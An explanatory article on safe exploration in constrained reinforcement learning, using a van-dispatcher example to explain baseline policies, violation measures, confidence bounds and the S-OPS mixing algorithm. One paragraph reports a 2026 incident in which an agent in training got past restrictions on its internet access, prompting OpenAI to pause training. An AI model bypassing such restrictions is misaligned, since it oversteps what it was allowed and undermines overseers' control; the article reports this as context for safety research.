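# Safe baseline policies for exploration in constrained reinforcement learning

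## What problem does a safe baseline policy solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Some of the actions it tries while learning may do harm. A safe baseline policy is a way of behaving that the designers know, before learning starts, will keep harm within a stated limit. The agent can follow this policy while it finds out which alternatives also stay within the limit.

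An invented example makes the numbers easy to follow. A dispatcher sends one van out each day by one of four routes, A to D. Each day brings a reward (the value of what the van delivers, on a scale from 0 to 1) and a cost, which is 1 if the van damages its load and 0 if it doesn't. On average the routes look like this:

| Route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 |
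| C | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The dispatcher knows none of these figures. The one firm rule is that the expected cost of a day may not exceed 0.30.

### Reward, cost and the constraint

Researchers usually model such a task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the agent is in some state (where the van is, how much fuel it has), picks an action, and receives a reward and a separate cost. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one complete run of the task. H is the number of steps in an episode, and T is the number of episodes. The dispatcher's episode is a day with a single decision, so H is 1 and there is only one state. Statisticians call this case a multi-armed bandit.

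Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and C(π) its expected total cost. The threshold τ is the largest expected cost that the rule allows in an episode. The objective is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study a demanding version of this problem in which the agent sees only noisy rewards and costs and does not initially know the transition probabilities.

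Because the constraint applies to the expected cost, a policy can sometimes take route A, even though A's cost is twice the threshold. The best permitted policy takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30, exactly the threshold, and it earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for always taking B. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) point out in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary Markov decision process has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may need a policy that does. The policy that mixes A and B satisfies the constraint even though the van is more likely than not to damage its load on days when it takes A.

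Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons for using a separate constraint instead of subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward. Designers cannot check in advance which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want, and a penalty that produces a safe policy at the end of training does not ensure safety during training. The dispatcher example illustrates the first problem. If each route's score is its reward minus w times its cost, route A scores highest for any w below 1, and driving A every day has a cost of 0.60. Route B scores highest when w is between 1 and 2, and C and D do when w is above 2. When w is exactly 1, A and B tie, and the score does not favor the one-quarter share that makes full use of the limit.

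Ray and his co-authors consider the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem somewhere else, since a badly designed cost function could still produce an unsafe agent. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That seems right, but every guarantee about a CMDP still depends on the costs measuring the harm people care about.

The usual yardstick for learning is regret: the total reward lost, over all episodes, against the best policy that satisfies the constraint. With π* for that best policy and πₜ for the policy in episode t:

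Regret(T) = Σₜ [R(π*) − R(πₜ)]

Picking among the four routes with equal probability earns 0.50 a day, which is 0.10 less than the best permitted policy, so its regret over a hundred days is 10. Regret can also be negative. Driving A every day earns 0.90, which is 0.30 more than the best permitted policy, but only because it exceeds the limit. A regret figure therefore means little without a figure for violation, the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the threshold.

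### Paying the cost in order to learn it

Exploration means taking actions that don't look best on current information, in order to learn more. This is a problem when costs are unknown, because the dispatcher can learn what route A costs only by sending a van down it and incurring that cost.

One trip doesn't settle the matter either, since a van on route A comes back intact four days in ten. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, it takes roughly 17 trips with an observed average near 0.60 to establish with 95% confidence that the true cost is above 0.30. Learning that the route shouldn't be driven every day therefore takes about 17 days of violation, at 0.30 a day.

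Engineers and computer scientists worried about this well before it became a topic in AI safety. Altman's book on CMDPs dates from 1999, and in 2008 Hans and colleagues proposed calling an agent safe if it never enters a state that humans have labelled unsafe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among the field's research problems and pointed out that standard exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally takes a random action, and R-max assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried is good. A bad action in a video game lowers the score, but one by a robot helicopter may crash it. More sophisticated exploration might be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more harm than one that acts at random.

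Designers can sometimes hard-code a safe response, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, conditions that a power grid is unlikely to meet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes several more general remedies, including an early form of the safe baseline approach, which builds a baseline policy from expert demonstrations and limits how far exploration strays from it.

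Ray and colleagues later built Safety Gym at OpenAI, a benchmark with 18 simulated environments in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They also proposed judging a training run by its cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, as well as by the final policy's behaviour.

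Their own results show why both figures are useful. PPO-Lagrangian, a common learning algorithm that adjusts its penalty on cost during training, finished with 2.6% of the excess cost of its unconstrained counterpart, but its cost rate over the whole run was 24.5% of the counterpart's. The first percentage counts only cost above the limit and the second counts all cost, so part of the gap is cost that the limit permits. Even so, the first figure alone leaves out the cost incurred during training. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to enforce the constraint at every update, finished with 59% of the unconstrained excess, which is worse than its design would suggest.

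Zheng and Ratliff point out that an agent without a model of its environment has to learn safety by trial and error, so it may well be unsafe early on. A proof, like a final test score, can leave out that early period. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the policy their algorithm returns from the policy it executes, which mixes in random actions to gather data. The paper's best bound on accumulated violation over T episodes grows like √T for the returned policies, but like T to the power 3/4 after counting the exploratory actions. At 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, that is 100 against 1,000.

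Harm during training is also a current concern outside simulators. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, quotes OpenAI as saying that the reward signal already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access barred, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

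### Three ways to count a violation

"Safe during training" can mean several very different things. Suppose that on Monday the dispatcher tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, which gives an expected cost of 0.40, or 0.1 above the threshold. On Tuesday the dispatcher drives B, which has an expected cost of 0.20, or 0.1 below the threshold.

The most forgiving measure is a net total, in which good episodes cancel bad ones. Zhou and colleagues call it soft violation. Writing [x]₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise, it is:

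[Σₜ (C(πₜ) − τ)]₊

For the two days this comes to zero. Hard violation adds up the positive excesses only:

Σₜ [C(πₜ) − τ]₊

Now the two days come to 0.1, because Tuesday's caution earns no credit against Monday. The strictest standard is zero violation in every episode with high probability, which requires that

P(C(πₜ) ≤ τ for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ that the designer picks. Monday alone breaks it. The δ here has nothing to do with how often vans damage their loads. It is the chance that misleading data will at some point in the whole run lead the learner to execute a policy whose expected cost is over the limit.

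If the dispatcher keeps repeating the same two days, the net total after a hundred days is still zero, but the hard violation is 5 and keeps growing in proportion to time. Zhou and colleagues warn about this possibility. However, if hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, soft violation does too. Even very slow growth in either measure does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe.

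The appropriate measure depends on what the cost represents. A net total suits a budget, where underspending in one month offsets overspending in another, but it is a poor measure of injuries. The cost rate from Safety Gym has the same weakness, and its designers admit that a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. They defend it by arguing that it counts all harm, including harm below the threshold, and that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events.

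### What the learner has to know on the first day

Zero violation in every episode includes the first episode, when the learner has no data. Suppose the dispatcher knows only that each route's expected cost lies between 0 and 1 and that a safe policy exists. Any policy for the first day puts at least half its probability on two of the four routes. Those two routes might cost 1 each and the other two nothing, in which case the first day's expected cost would be at least 0.50, even though a perfectly safe choice was available. No algorithm can rule this out, because it has no information yet about which routes are safe.

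Liu and colleagues say that, in general, it may be impossible to guarantee zero constraint violation without a known safe policy. In that case, they settle for keeping the net total violation bounded, however long learning continues.

The amount of missing knowledge can be small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Very little prior knowledge of tigers is enough to choose the book.

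A baseline policy is a complete policy that the designers already know satisfies the constraint, so the agent can act on this prior knowledge immediately. For instance, the dispatcher might know from old records that choosing among the four routes uniformly at random has an expected cost of at most 0.25, without knowing which routes are bad. The dispatcher can safely follow this policy from the first day while collecting data about all four routes.

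The room a baseline leaves for exploration depends on the baseline margin, d, which is the threshold minus the known upper bound on the baseline's expected cost. For the dispatcher, d is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. If the records supported only a bound of 0.28, d would shrink to 0.02, even though the true cost of uniform choice would be the same. If d were zero, the baseline would still be safe, but the dispatcher would have no slack to cover a route that might have a high cost.

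The Slater margin, ρ, is the largest margin that any policy achieves. Driving C every day has a cost of 0.10, the lowest of any policy, so ρ is 0.20 here. The name comes from Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which requires at least one solution to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. The baseline margin can never exceed the Slater margin, because the baseline is one of the policies compared and a valid upper bound on its cost can't be below the true cost. The gap between the two margins comes from a lack of knowledge. A margin of 0.20 is achievable from the start, but a dispatcher who doesn't know that C and D are the gentle routes can count on only 0.05.

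Liu and colleagues' zero-violation guarantee assumes that the agent has a safe baseline policy and knows its expected cost, though they show that the second requirement can be relaxed. Zheng and Ratliff also need a baseline. They call this assumption common and suggest that the baseline could come from prior information about which states are safe, but they leave the question of how to choose one in general to future work.

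## Why can choosing a route at random be safe?

The dispatcher needs only one fact about the roads to get a baseline. Suppose one road crew maintains all four routes. Each night it digs up a stretch of one route, and a van that crosses the roadworks the next day damages its load. Nothing else damages loads. The crew spends 60% of its nights on A, 20% on B and 10% each on C and D, which gives the expected costs of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The dispatcher doesn't know these percentages and can't find out in advance where the crew has been, but does know that there is only one crew.

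If the dispatcher rolls a four-sided die to choose the route, the van meets the roadworks with probability 0.25 wherever they are, and this is below the limit of 0.30.

### Two reasons to randomise

The best permitted policy also randomises, but for an unrelated reason. It takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, and only someone who already knew the costs and rewards could pick it. No permitted policy does better, because no route's reward exceeds its expected cost plus 0.30. The two numbers are equal for A (0.90) and B (0.50), while for C and D the reward is 0.30 and the cost plus 0.30 is 0.40. The same limit applies to any mix of routes. A permitted policy costs at most 0.30, so it earns at most 0.60, which is what this mix of A and B earns.

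A policy earns the full 0.60 only if it never uses C or D and its average cost is exactly 0.30. The only such policy takes A on a quarter of the days and B on the rest. Mixing A with C would allow A on 40% of days, but the reward on C days is so low that the average reward would be only 0.54.

With one state and one limit on cost, there is always an optimal policy that uses at most two actions. In larger problems, randomness can be a drawback. In the grid-world experiments of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), randomised solutions sometimes led to random walks that explored inefficiently, so the experimenters removed the randomness, erring on the side of safety.

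The best permitted policy, then, randomises in order to use up the limit. A dispatcher who can't tell the routes apart chooses uniformly for lack of information, and so spends half the days on C and D, which a fully informed dispatcher would never drive.

### Averaging over the routes

Write c₁ to cₙ for the expected costs of n routes. A policy that picks each route with probability 1/n has an expected cost of

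C(uniform) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The expected cost of choosing a route uniformly at random is the mean of the route costs, which depends only on their total and the number of routes, n. If a dispatcher knows that the total is at most S, then uniform choice has an expected cost of at most S/n, even if the dispatcher doesn't know how the total is divided among the routes. With one crew, at most one of the four routes can damage a load on any given day, so S is 1 and the bound is 1/4. The expected cost is the same whether route A accounts for the whole total or each route accounts for a quarter of it.

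The bound also holds on each day, so it is more robust than an average over past data. If the crew moved to route B for a month, the daily cost would still be 0.25 under uniform choice, but 0.75 under the mix of A and B that was best for the old pattern.

Whether choosing a route at random is safe depends on the ratio of hazards to routes. With one crew and three routes, a uniform choice could have an expected cost of 0.33, which is over the limit of 0.30. With two crews and four routes, the expected cost could be 0.50, and the dispatcher would need seven routes to bring it below 0.30.

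The one-crew fact therefore gives the dispatcher a baseline margin d of 0.05, while the Slater margin ρ is 0.20. Zuo and Stradi (2026) define both margins for several constraints at once in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. The baseline margin is the smallest gap between any of the baseline's known cost bounds and its threshold, and the Slater margin is the largest slack that a single policy can keep on all the constraints together. If a second rule capped late deliveries at 40%, and the dispatcher knew only that uniform choice makes at most 38% late, d would fall to 0.02 however large the margin on damage was.

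The margin of 0.05 already gives the dispatcher a little freedom. If at most one route is hazardous each day, a policy's expected cost can't exceed the largest probability it puts on any single route. The dispatcher can therefore raise any route from 25% to 30% and stay within the rule. Driving A and B 30% of the time each, and C and D 20% each, would earn 0.54 instead of 0.50, but the dispatcher doesn't yet know that A and B are the routes to favour. The best permitted policy puts 75% on B, but the dispatcher would need data on B to know that this is safe, since the one-crew fact alone isn't enough.

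### An opponent who blocks a route

The road crew isn't trying to catch anyone. Suppose instead that a thief waits on one of n routes each day, knows the dispatcher's policy, and robs the van if it comes by. Let pᵢ be the probability that the dispatcher picks route i and qᵢ the probability that the thief waits there. If the two choose independently, the chance of a robbery is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

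When every pᵢ equals 1/n, this sum is 1/n whatever the thief does, because the qᵢ add up to 1. Any other policy puts more than 1/n on some route, and the thief can wait there, so no policy can guarantee the dispatcher a lower risk than uniform choice. The thief can likewise guarantee a 1/n chance of catching the van by waiting on a route chosen uniformly at random.

The thief may know the odds of each route but must not know which route the die selected. If a dispatcher rolls the die for the whole month in advance and posts the results where the thief can read them, the routes are still uniformly random, but the dispatcher may lose a van every day. A driver who ignores the die on rainy mornings may also lose the van if the thief can see the rain.

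Choosing each route with equal probability minimizes the worst-case expected cost only when a robbery would cost the same on every route. Suppose a robbery on A costs 2, because the thief there also takes the van, and a robbery on any other route costs 1. The expected cost of uniform choice could then be as high as 0.50. To minimize the worst case, the dispatcher should make probability times cost equal across routes, by choosing A with probability 1/7 and each of the others with probability 2/7. The worst-case expected cost is then 2/7, or about 0.29. If the threshold is 0.30, this policy is a safe baseline, but uniform choice is not.

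At a risk of 1/4 a day, the probability that the thief catches the van at least once in ten days is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. That is acceptable under a rule that limits expected daily cost, but not if one robbery would end the business.

Learning can weaken the protection against an opponent. Zuo and Stradi let the losses (the reverse of rewards) change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but they assume that every episode's costs come from the same fixed distribution. A thief who adapts to the dispatcher's habits breaks that assumption. If the dispatcher starts to favour A because it has been quiet for a month, the thief can move there and rob the van more easily than before.

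### Sharing out a load

In the examples so far, a route's safety doesn't depend on how many vans use it. On a congested road or a busy server, the crowding causes the harm. Suppose 80 vans an hour have to cross town by four roads, each of which can carry 25. An even split puts 20 on each road, and everyone gets through. If all 80 drivers take whichever road was fastest yesterday, that road jams. In general, an even split across n roads is safe when every road can carry at least 1/n of the traffic.

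Here a random split is slightly worse than an orderly one. If each driver picks a road at random, each road gets 20 vans an hour on average, but any given road gets more than 25 in about 8% of hours. Sending the vans to the four roads in rotation avoids this.

An even split can fail when capacities differ. If two of the roads can carry 40 vans an hour and the other two only 10, the four roads can carry 100 in total, but sending 20 down each would jam the two small ones. Splitting in proportion to capacity (32, 32, 8 and 8) works, but it requires knowing the capacities.

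Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to queues face this problem. They call a policy stable if it keeps the queues from growing without limit. Stability plays much the same role as a cost threshold, because learning in a system whose backlog grows forever is both useless and harmful.

In *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai and Gluzman (2020) used a neural network to decide which waiting jobs each server should handle next. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation, which changes a policy in small steps. They proved that a small enough change to a stable policy leaves it stable, so the result applies only if training starts from a stable policy.

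In Dai and Gluzman's simplest test, with two servers and three types of job, the usual random starting weights gave a policy close to uniform choice. This policy was safe because they had forbidden servers to idle while work was waiting, and in that network any policy that follows this rule, uniform or not, keeps the queues under control.

Dai and Gluzman then moved to larger networks, with 6 to 21 types of job and every server loaded to 90% of capacity. In these networks, the same kind of starting weights could give an unstable policy, so they first trained the neural network to imitate a different random policy, which gives each queue priority in proportion to its length. If one queue at a server holds 30 jobs and another holds 10, the longer one gets priority three times out of four. They show that if the queues grow without limit under this policy, no other policy could have controlled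 them either. Starting from there, the trained policies had 3% to 13% fewer jobs in the system than the best-tuned version of a strong existing method. This was all in simulation, so an unstable start would only have wasted computing time.

*RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) presents an algorithm that explores in some episodes and uses what it has learned in the others, exploring less often over time. While exploring, it chooses actions uniformly at random as long as every queue is at or below a set length U. Once any queue exceeds U, a policy already known to be stable takes over until the queues are short again.

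One of their test problems shows why the guard is necessary. A single server divides its time between two queues. Serving the longer queue keeps both under control whenever their combined demand is less than the server's full time. If the first queue needs 60% of that time and the second needs 20%, the server has time to spare, but choosing between them by coin toss gives each queue half, so the first grows without limit. In simulations of this problem with U set to 8, RL-QN cut the average backlog by 23.1% compared with always serving the longer queue. RL-QN needs a stable policy from the start, and Liu, Xie and Modiano leave the case without one to future work.

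The safe policy in RL-QN doesn't have to be random, and in its routing problem it sends everything down one fixed path. The fallback policy for the web-request balancer that Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* isn't random either. When the longest of the balancer's ten server queues passes 100 requests, the fallback takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue. Through three sudden changes in workload, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times stayed under 100 milliseconds. Mao and colleagues had to add a penalty for triggering the fallback. The fallback performed better than the agent's initial random policy, so without the penalty the agent would have learned to trigger the fallback quickly and rely on it.

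### Uniform over turns or over routes?

"Choose uniformly at random" is ambiguous when a route involves more than one decision. Suppose the first junction offers a choice between route A and a second road, which later splits into B, C and D. A driver who chooses uniformly at each junction takes A half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. A driver who chooses uniformly among the four complete routes takes A a quarter of the time.

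If route A is certain to damage the load and the other routes are harmless, the chance of damage is 0.50 when choosing evenly among turns and 0.25 when choosing evenly among routes. Only the second is within the limit of 0.30. With the crew's actual habits, choosing evenly among turns would give a chance of about 0.37, which is still too high.

A driver can produce the safe version one junction at a time by weighting each turn by the number of complete routes beyond it. At the first junction, the driver takes A with probability 1/4 and the other road with probability 3/4, then picks evenly among B, C and D. This requires a map, so an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead can't do it. Since a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, the obvious way to program a uniform policy makes the turns at each junction equally likely, rather than the complete routes.

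Choosing a route uniformly at random isn't always safer, because routes can share a stretch of road. The table gives the cost when one place is certain to damage the load and all other places are harmless.

| Location of the hazard | Uniform over turns | Uniform over routes |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Route B, after the split | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| The road shared by B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.75 |

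Knowing that there is only one crew gives a bound of 1/4 only if the crew can block at most one route at a time. A crew on the shared road blocks three. If the crew might be there or on A, no policy can guarantee a cost below 0.50, because every trip starts on one of those two roads. To get the 1/4 bound, the dispatcher needs four routes with no stretch in common.

Choosing exits at random is more dangerous in longer tasks because the expected damage adds up. A trip might pass through ten junctions, each with four exits, one of which always does one unit of damage. A driver who picks exits at random has an expected damage of 0.25 at each junction and 2.5 over the trip. A limit of 0.30 for the whole trip would allow an average of only 0.03 per junction.

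### What the dispatcher has to know, and how

The one-crew fact is a structural bound, a fact about how the task works that limits a policy's cost before anyone has tried it. The rule about idle servers in Dai and Gluzman's small network is another. These bounds are valuable because they hold from the first day and, if the fact is true, carry no small probability δ of error from unlucky data. Mao and colleagues think that engineers can usually find a guaranteed-safe fallback policy for computer systems, though their shortest-queue rule works only while the servers have enough total capacity. They give self-driving cars as a case without such a fallback.

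The other source of knowledge is a record of the same policy in use. Suppose nobody knows anything about road crews, but the previous dispatcher assigned routes by die for years in order to be fair to the drivers, and loads came back damaged on 25% of days. After N such days, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true cost is at most

0.25 + √(ln 20 / 2N)

Bringing this down to 0.30 takes 600 days of records, and the baseline is then safe but has no margin. A margin of 0.02 requires lowering it to 0.28, which takes about 1,665 days, or four and a half years. A bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes would cut the 600 days to roughly 250. But knowing that there was only one crew gave a better figure without any records.

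Records of one policy may be useless for judging another. If the previous dispatcher drove C and D on nine days in ten and B on the tenth, the records would show damage on about 11% of days. That figure can't be used to estimate the damage from a policy that takes A a quarter of the time, because nobody ever drove A. Old records also stop being a good guide when conditions change, for example if the council hires a second crew.

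A dispatcher with no records could start choosing routes by rolling a die and keep count of the results. Zheng and Ratliff do something like this as a practical heuristic, running their baseline until its estimated cost, with an allowance for error, falls within the limit. This is reasonable because they already assume the baseline is safe and are waiting for the estimates to confirm it. If that assumption were false, running the baseline during this period would itself break the limit.

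Without a structural bound or records, uniform choice carries the usual risks of exploration, and much reinforcement learning uses it this way. In one experiment from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), a uniformly random controller was the source of danger, and an algorithm had to learn which actions would lead to failure and keep the controller away from them. Because a random controller may try anything, the algorithm had to map the entire safe region. After 197 samples, its map still left out 9% of that region.

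Choosing uniformly among four routes violates an expected cost limit of 0.30 when their expected costs total more than 1.2. Suppose two of the routes cross rough ground and have an expected cost of 0.9 each, while the other two never damage anything. The total is 1.8, so uniform choice has an expected cost of 0.45. Over a hundred days, the dispatcher should expect 45 damaged loads, while the limit allows 30.

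Driving either of the smooth routes every day would be perfectly safe in this case. It damages no loads, so the Slater margin is 0.30, larger than in the original example. But the dispatcher doesn't know which routes are smooth, and choosing evenly among all four exceeds the damage limit. A dispatcher who wrongly believed that only one route could be bad would also be slow to notice the mistake from the overall damage rate. With an observed average near 0.45, the dispatcher would need about 67 days to establish with 95% confidence that the policy is over the limit. By then it would have damaged about 30 loads, ten more than the rule allows.

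## How does a learner try new policies without breaking the constraint?

Choosing uniformly among the four routes keeps the dispatcher within the rule, but it earns 0.50 a day when the best permitted policy earns 0.60. To close the gap, the dispatcher has to favour some routes over others, but on the first day no one can rule out that route A damages every load. Researchers have found two main ways to try such a policy safely. The dispatcher can use it rarely enough that the baseline makes up for any extra damage, or wait until the data show that it fits within the limit. Both require knowing how wrong the current estimates could be.

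### Confidence bounds

By Hoeffding's inequality, the dispatcher needed 17 trips to show that route A costs more than 0.30, but that figure was for a single check. A learner that acts on its estimates every day needs the inequality to hold for every route on every day, so it divides the allowed error probability δ among all the checks. With four routes, T days and a possible error in either direction, a route's true cost is within this distance of its average over N trips:

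b(N) = √(ln(8T/δ) / 2N)

For 1,000 days and δ = 0.05, b(N) is about 2.45/√N. This is twice the distance in the single check, so the dispatcher needs four times as many trips, or about 67 instead of 17. The increase is modest, given that b(N) guards against 8,000 possible errors instead of one.

The pessimistic estimate of a route's cost is the average plus b(N), and the optimistic estimate is the average minus b(N). Both are kept between 0 and 1. If the average cost over 100 trips on A is 0.60, A's true cost lies between about 0.36 and 0.85. For a policy that uses several routes, the dispatcher weights each route's estimate by the probability of driving that route.

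In longer tasks, the learner also doesn't know where its actions lead. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) deal with this by finding the highest probability that a policy could reach each state and action, given the data so far. They multiply each probability by the pessimistic cost of that state and action, then add up the results.

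Like old records, these bounds can mislead if the road crew changes its habits.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Many exploration algorithms treat an untested option as if it were as good as the data allow. Either the option is that good, or the learner tries it and finds out otherwise. Applying the same optimism to costs is dangerous. On the first day, route A has an optimistic reward of 1 and an optimistic cost of 0, so an optimistic dispatcher could drive it every day. The optimistic cost would typically take about 67 trips to rise above 0.30, and by then the violations would add up to about 20. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues) describes the same problem in CMDPs, where a policy can satisfy the constraint in the optimistic model and break it in the real environment.

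Being pessimistic about both cost and reward also fails. A dispatcher who assumed that A had a cost of 1 and a reward of 0 would have no reason to try it.

Safe exploration algorithms combine optimism about reward, which gives the learner a reason to try unfamiliar actions, with pessimism about cost, which limits how much it may try them. But before the learner has any data, the pessimistic cost estimate is 1 for every policy, so it still needs the baseline to get started.

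### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), starts exploring in the first episode. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Choose a candidate policy that looks good on reward and whose *optimistic* cost is at most τ.
2. Compute the candidate's *pessimistic* cost, w.
3. If w is at most τ, set the mixing probability λ to 0. Otherwise set λ = (w − τ)/(w − c), where c is the known upper bound on the baseline's expected cost.
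4. Run the baseline with probability λ and the candidate with probability 1 − λ, then update the estimates.

The candidate can be a policy that breaks the constraint, because step 1 uses optimistic costs. Safety comes from the choice of λ. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the candidate's true cost is at most w, and the baseline's is at most c. When w is above τ, this gives:

λ C(baseline) + (1 − λ) C(candidate) ≤ λc + (1 − λ)w

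= w − λ(w − c) = w − (w − τ) = τ

When w is at most τ, the candidate is safe to run by itself. In the original analysis, the learner knows the baseline's exact cost, but Zuo and Stradi show that an upper bound on that cost is enough.

For the dispatcher, τ is 0.30 and c is 0.25, which gives these mixing probabilities:

| Candidate's pessimistic cost, w | λ | How often the candidate runs |
|---|---|---|
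| 1.00 | 0.933 | 1 episode in 15 |
| 0.60 | 0.857 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.500 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.30 or less | 0 | every episode |

The candidate's share of episodes is 1 − λ = d/(w − c), the baseline margin divided by the most the candidate could add to the baseline's cost. If the records showed only that the baseline's cost was at most 0.28, a candidate with w = 1 would run in 1 episode in 36 instead of 1 in 15.

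Suppose the first candidate is to drive A every day. (S-OPS itself starts with a uniform candidate, which for this dispatcher would be the same as the baseline.) The dispatcher knows nothing about A, so w is 1 and the candidate runs on one day in 15. Including the days when uniform choice picks A, the van takes A 30% of the time, which is the most the one-crew fact allows for any route. The expected cost would be 0.30 if the crew were on A every night. With the crew's actual habits, it is 0.273.

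As trips on A accumulate, w falls towards 0.60, but even with perfect knowledge, the dispatcher could drive A every day in only 1 episode in 7. S-OPS improves further by changing the candidate. Once A's optimistic cost rises above 0.30, driving it every day no longer qualifies in step 1, and the algorithm must consider policies that use A less. The best permitted policy qualifies from the beginning, because its optimistic cost never exceeds its true cost of 0.30 while the bounds hold.

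Because rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, S-OPS shifts probability towards actions with low estimated losses instead of simply averaging rewards. Its estimates tend to understate the loss of actions it rarely takes. After this shift, it moves to the nearest policy that qualifies.

With several constraints, the learner computes λ for each and uses the largest. The earlier cap allows at most 40% late deliveries, and uniform choice makes at most 38% late. An untested candidate would therefore require λ = 0.60/0.62 = 0.968, so the dispatcher could run it only one day in 31, even though the damage rule alone would allow one day in 15.

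### What the guarantee covers

The proof limits the expected cost, averaged over the learner's random choice of policy. If the learner draws the candidate, though, it runs that policy for the whole episode and may break the constraint. Zuo and Stradi state explicitly that their mixture is safe even when the candidate isn't.

If w stayed at 1 for 150 days, the dispatcher would expect to run the candidate on about 10 of them. On those days A has an expected cost of 0.60, twice the limit. The zero-violation guarantee is based on the expected cost before the coin toss, which is 0.273 every day, so it counts no violations. If each day were judged by the policy the coin selected, there would be 10 violations of 0.30 each, for a total of 3.

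The best permitted policy also drives A on a quarter of days, so anyone who rejects the S-OPS mixture because some days are riskier than others should reject that policy too. But the dispatcher would know the risk of the best permitted policy, whereas an untested candidate could be much worse than anyone expects. In a ten-step task where each step can cost up to 1, with the same τ and c, a completely unknown candidate could run in 1 episode in 195, and it might cost 10 in that episode.

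Whether the average risk is the right thing to limit depends partly on who bears the risk. If customers hand over their parcels before the toss, each faces the same risk of 0.273. A customer whose parcel is loaded after the coin has selected A faces a risk of 0.60, and may not be reassured that the risk is lower on the other 14 days.

The guarantee also depends on the confidence bounds. Stradi and colleagues prove that S-OPS is safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ, so a designer who wants 95% confidence would set δ to 0.01.

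### Why toss the coin only once?

S-OPS randomly chooses one of two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Choosing again at every step can violate the constraint even if each policy is safe on its own.

Suppose a van first takes either the north road or the south road, then turns left or right. On the north road, left is safe and right always destroys the load. On the south road, it's the other way round. The baseline policy takes the north road and would turn left on either road. The candidate policy takes the south road and would turn right on either road, so both policies have an expected cost of zero.

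If the driver tosses a fair coin at the start to choose one of the two policies and follows it for the whole trip, the load always arrives safely. If the driver tosses again at the second junction, half of all trips combine the first turn of one policy with the second turn of the other. The load is lost on those trips, which raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.50. The safety proof does not apply to this driver because it averages the costs of two policies that are each followed for a whole trip.

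The learner can randomise at each step and get the same result as a single toss if, at every state, it weights the two policies by how likely each was to have brought it there. On the north road, only the baseline could have done so, so the driver turns left with certainty. But computing these weights requires knowing where actions lead. Liu and colleagues use this construction in a proof, where it matches the single toss exactly only under the estimated transition probabilities. With one toss per episode, the learner can combine the policies without knowing the transitions, because it only has to remember the result of the toss.

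### Blending actions instead of tossing a coin

The idea of diluting a risky choice with a safe one is older than S-OPS. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, study problems in which an action is a list of quantities, such as the doses in a combination of drugs, and the expected reward is a linear function of them. Their safety rule is a floor on expected reward instead of a ceiling on cost. The learner explores by taking a weighted average of a safe action and a random one:

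action = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action

The largest safe value of ρ, the random action's share of the blend, is calculated in the same way as the mixing probability. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline's reward was 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, so exploration could lower the reward by at most 0.448. Replacing the safe action completely could lower it by at most 2, so ρ could be as high as 0.448/2, or 22.4%. As the learner gathers data, it can replace the baseline with another action whose pessimistic reward is at least as high as the baseline's known reward. It takes the action that looks best, without blending, only when it has enough data and that action's pessimistic reward is above the floor. The expected reward stayed above the floor throughout all 250 simulated runs.

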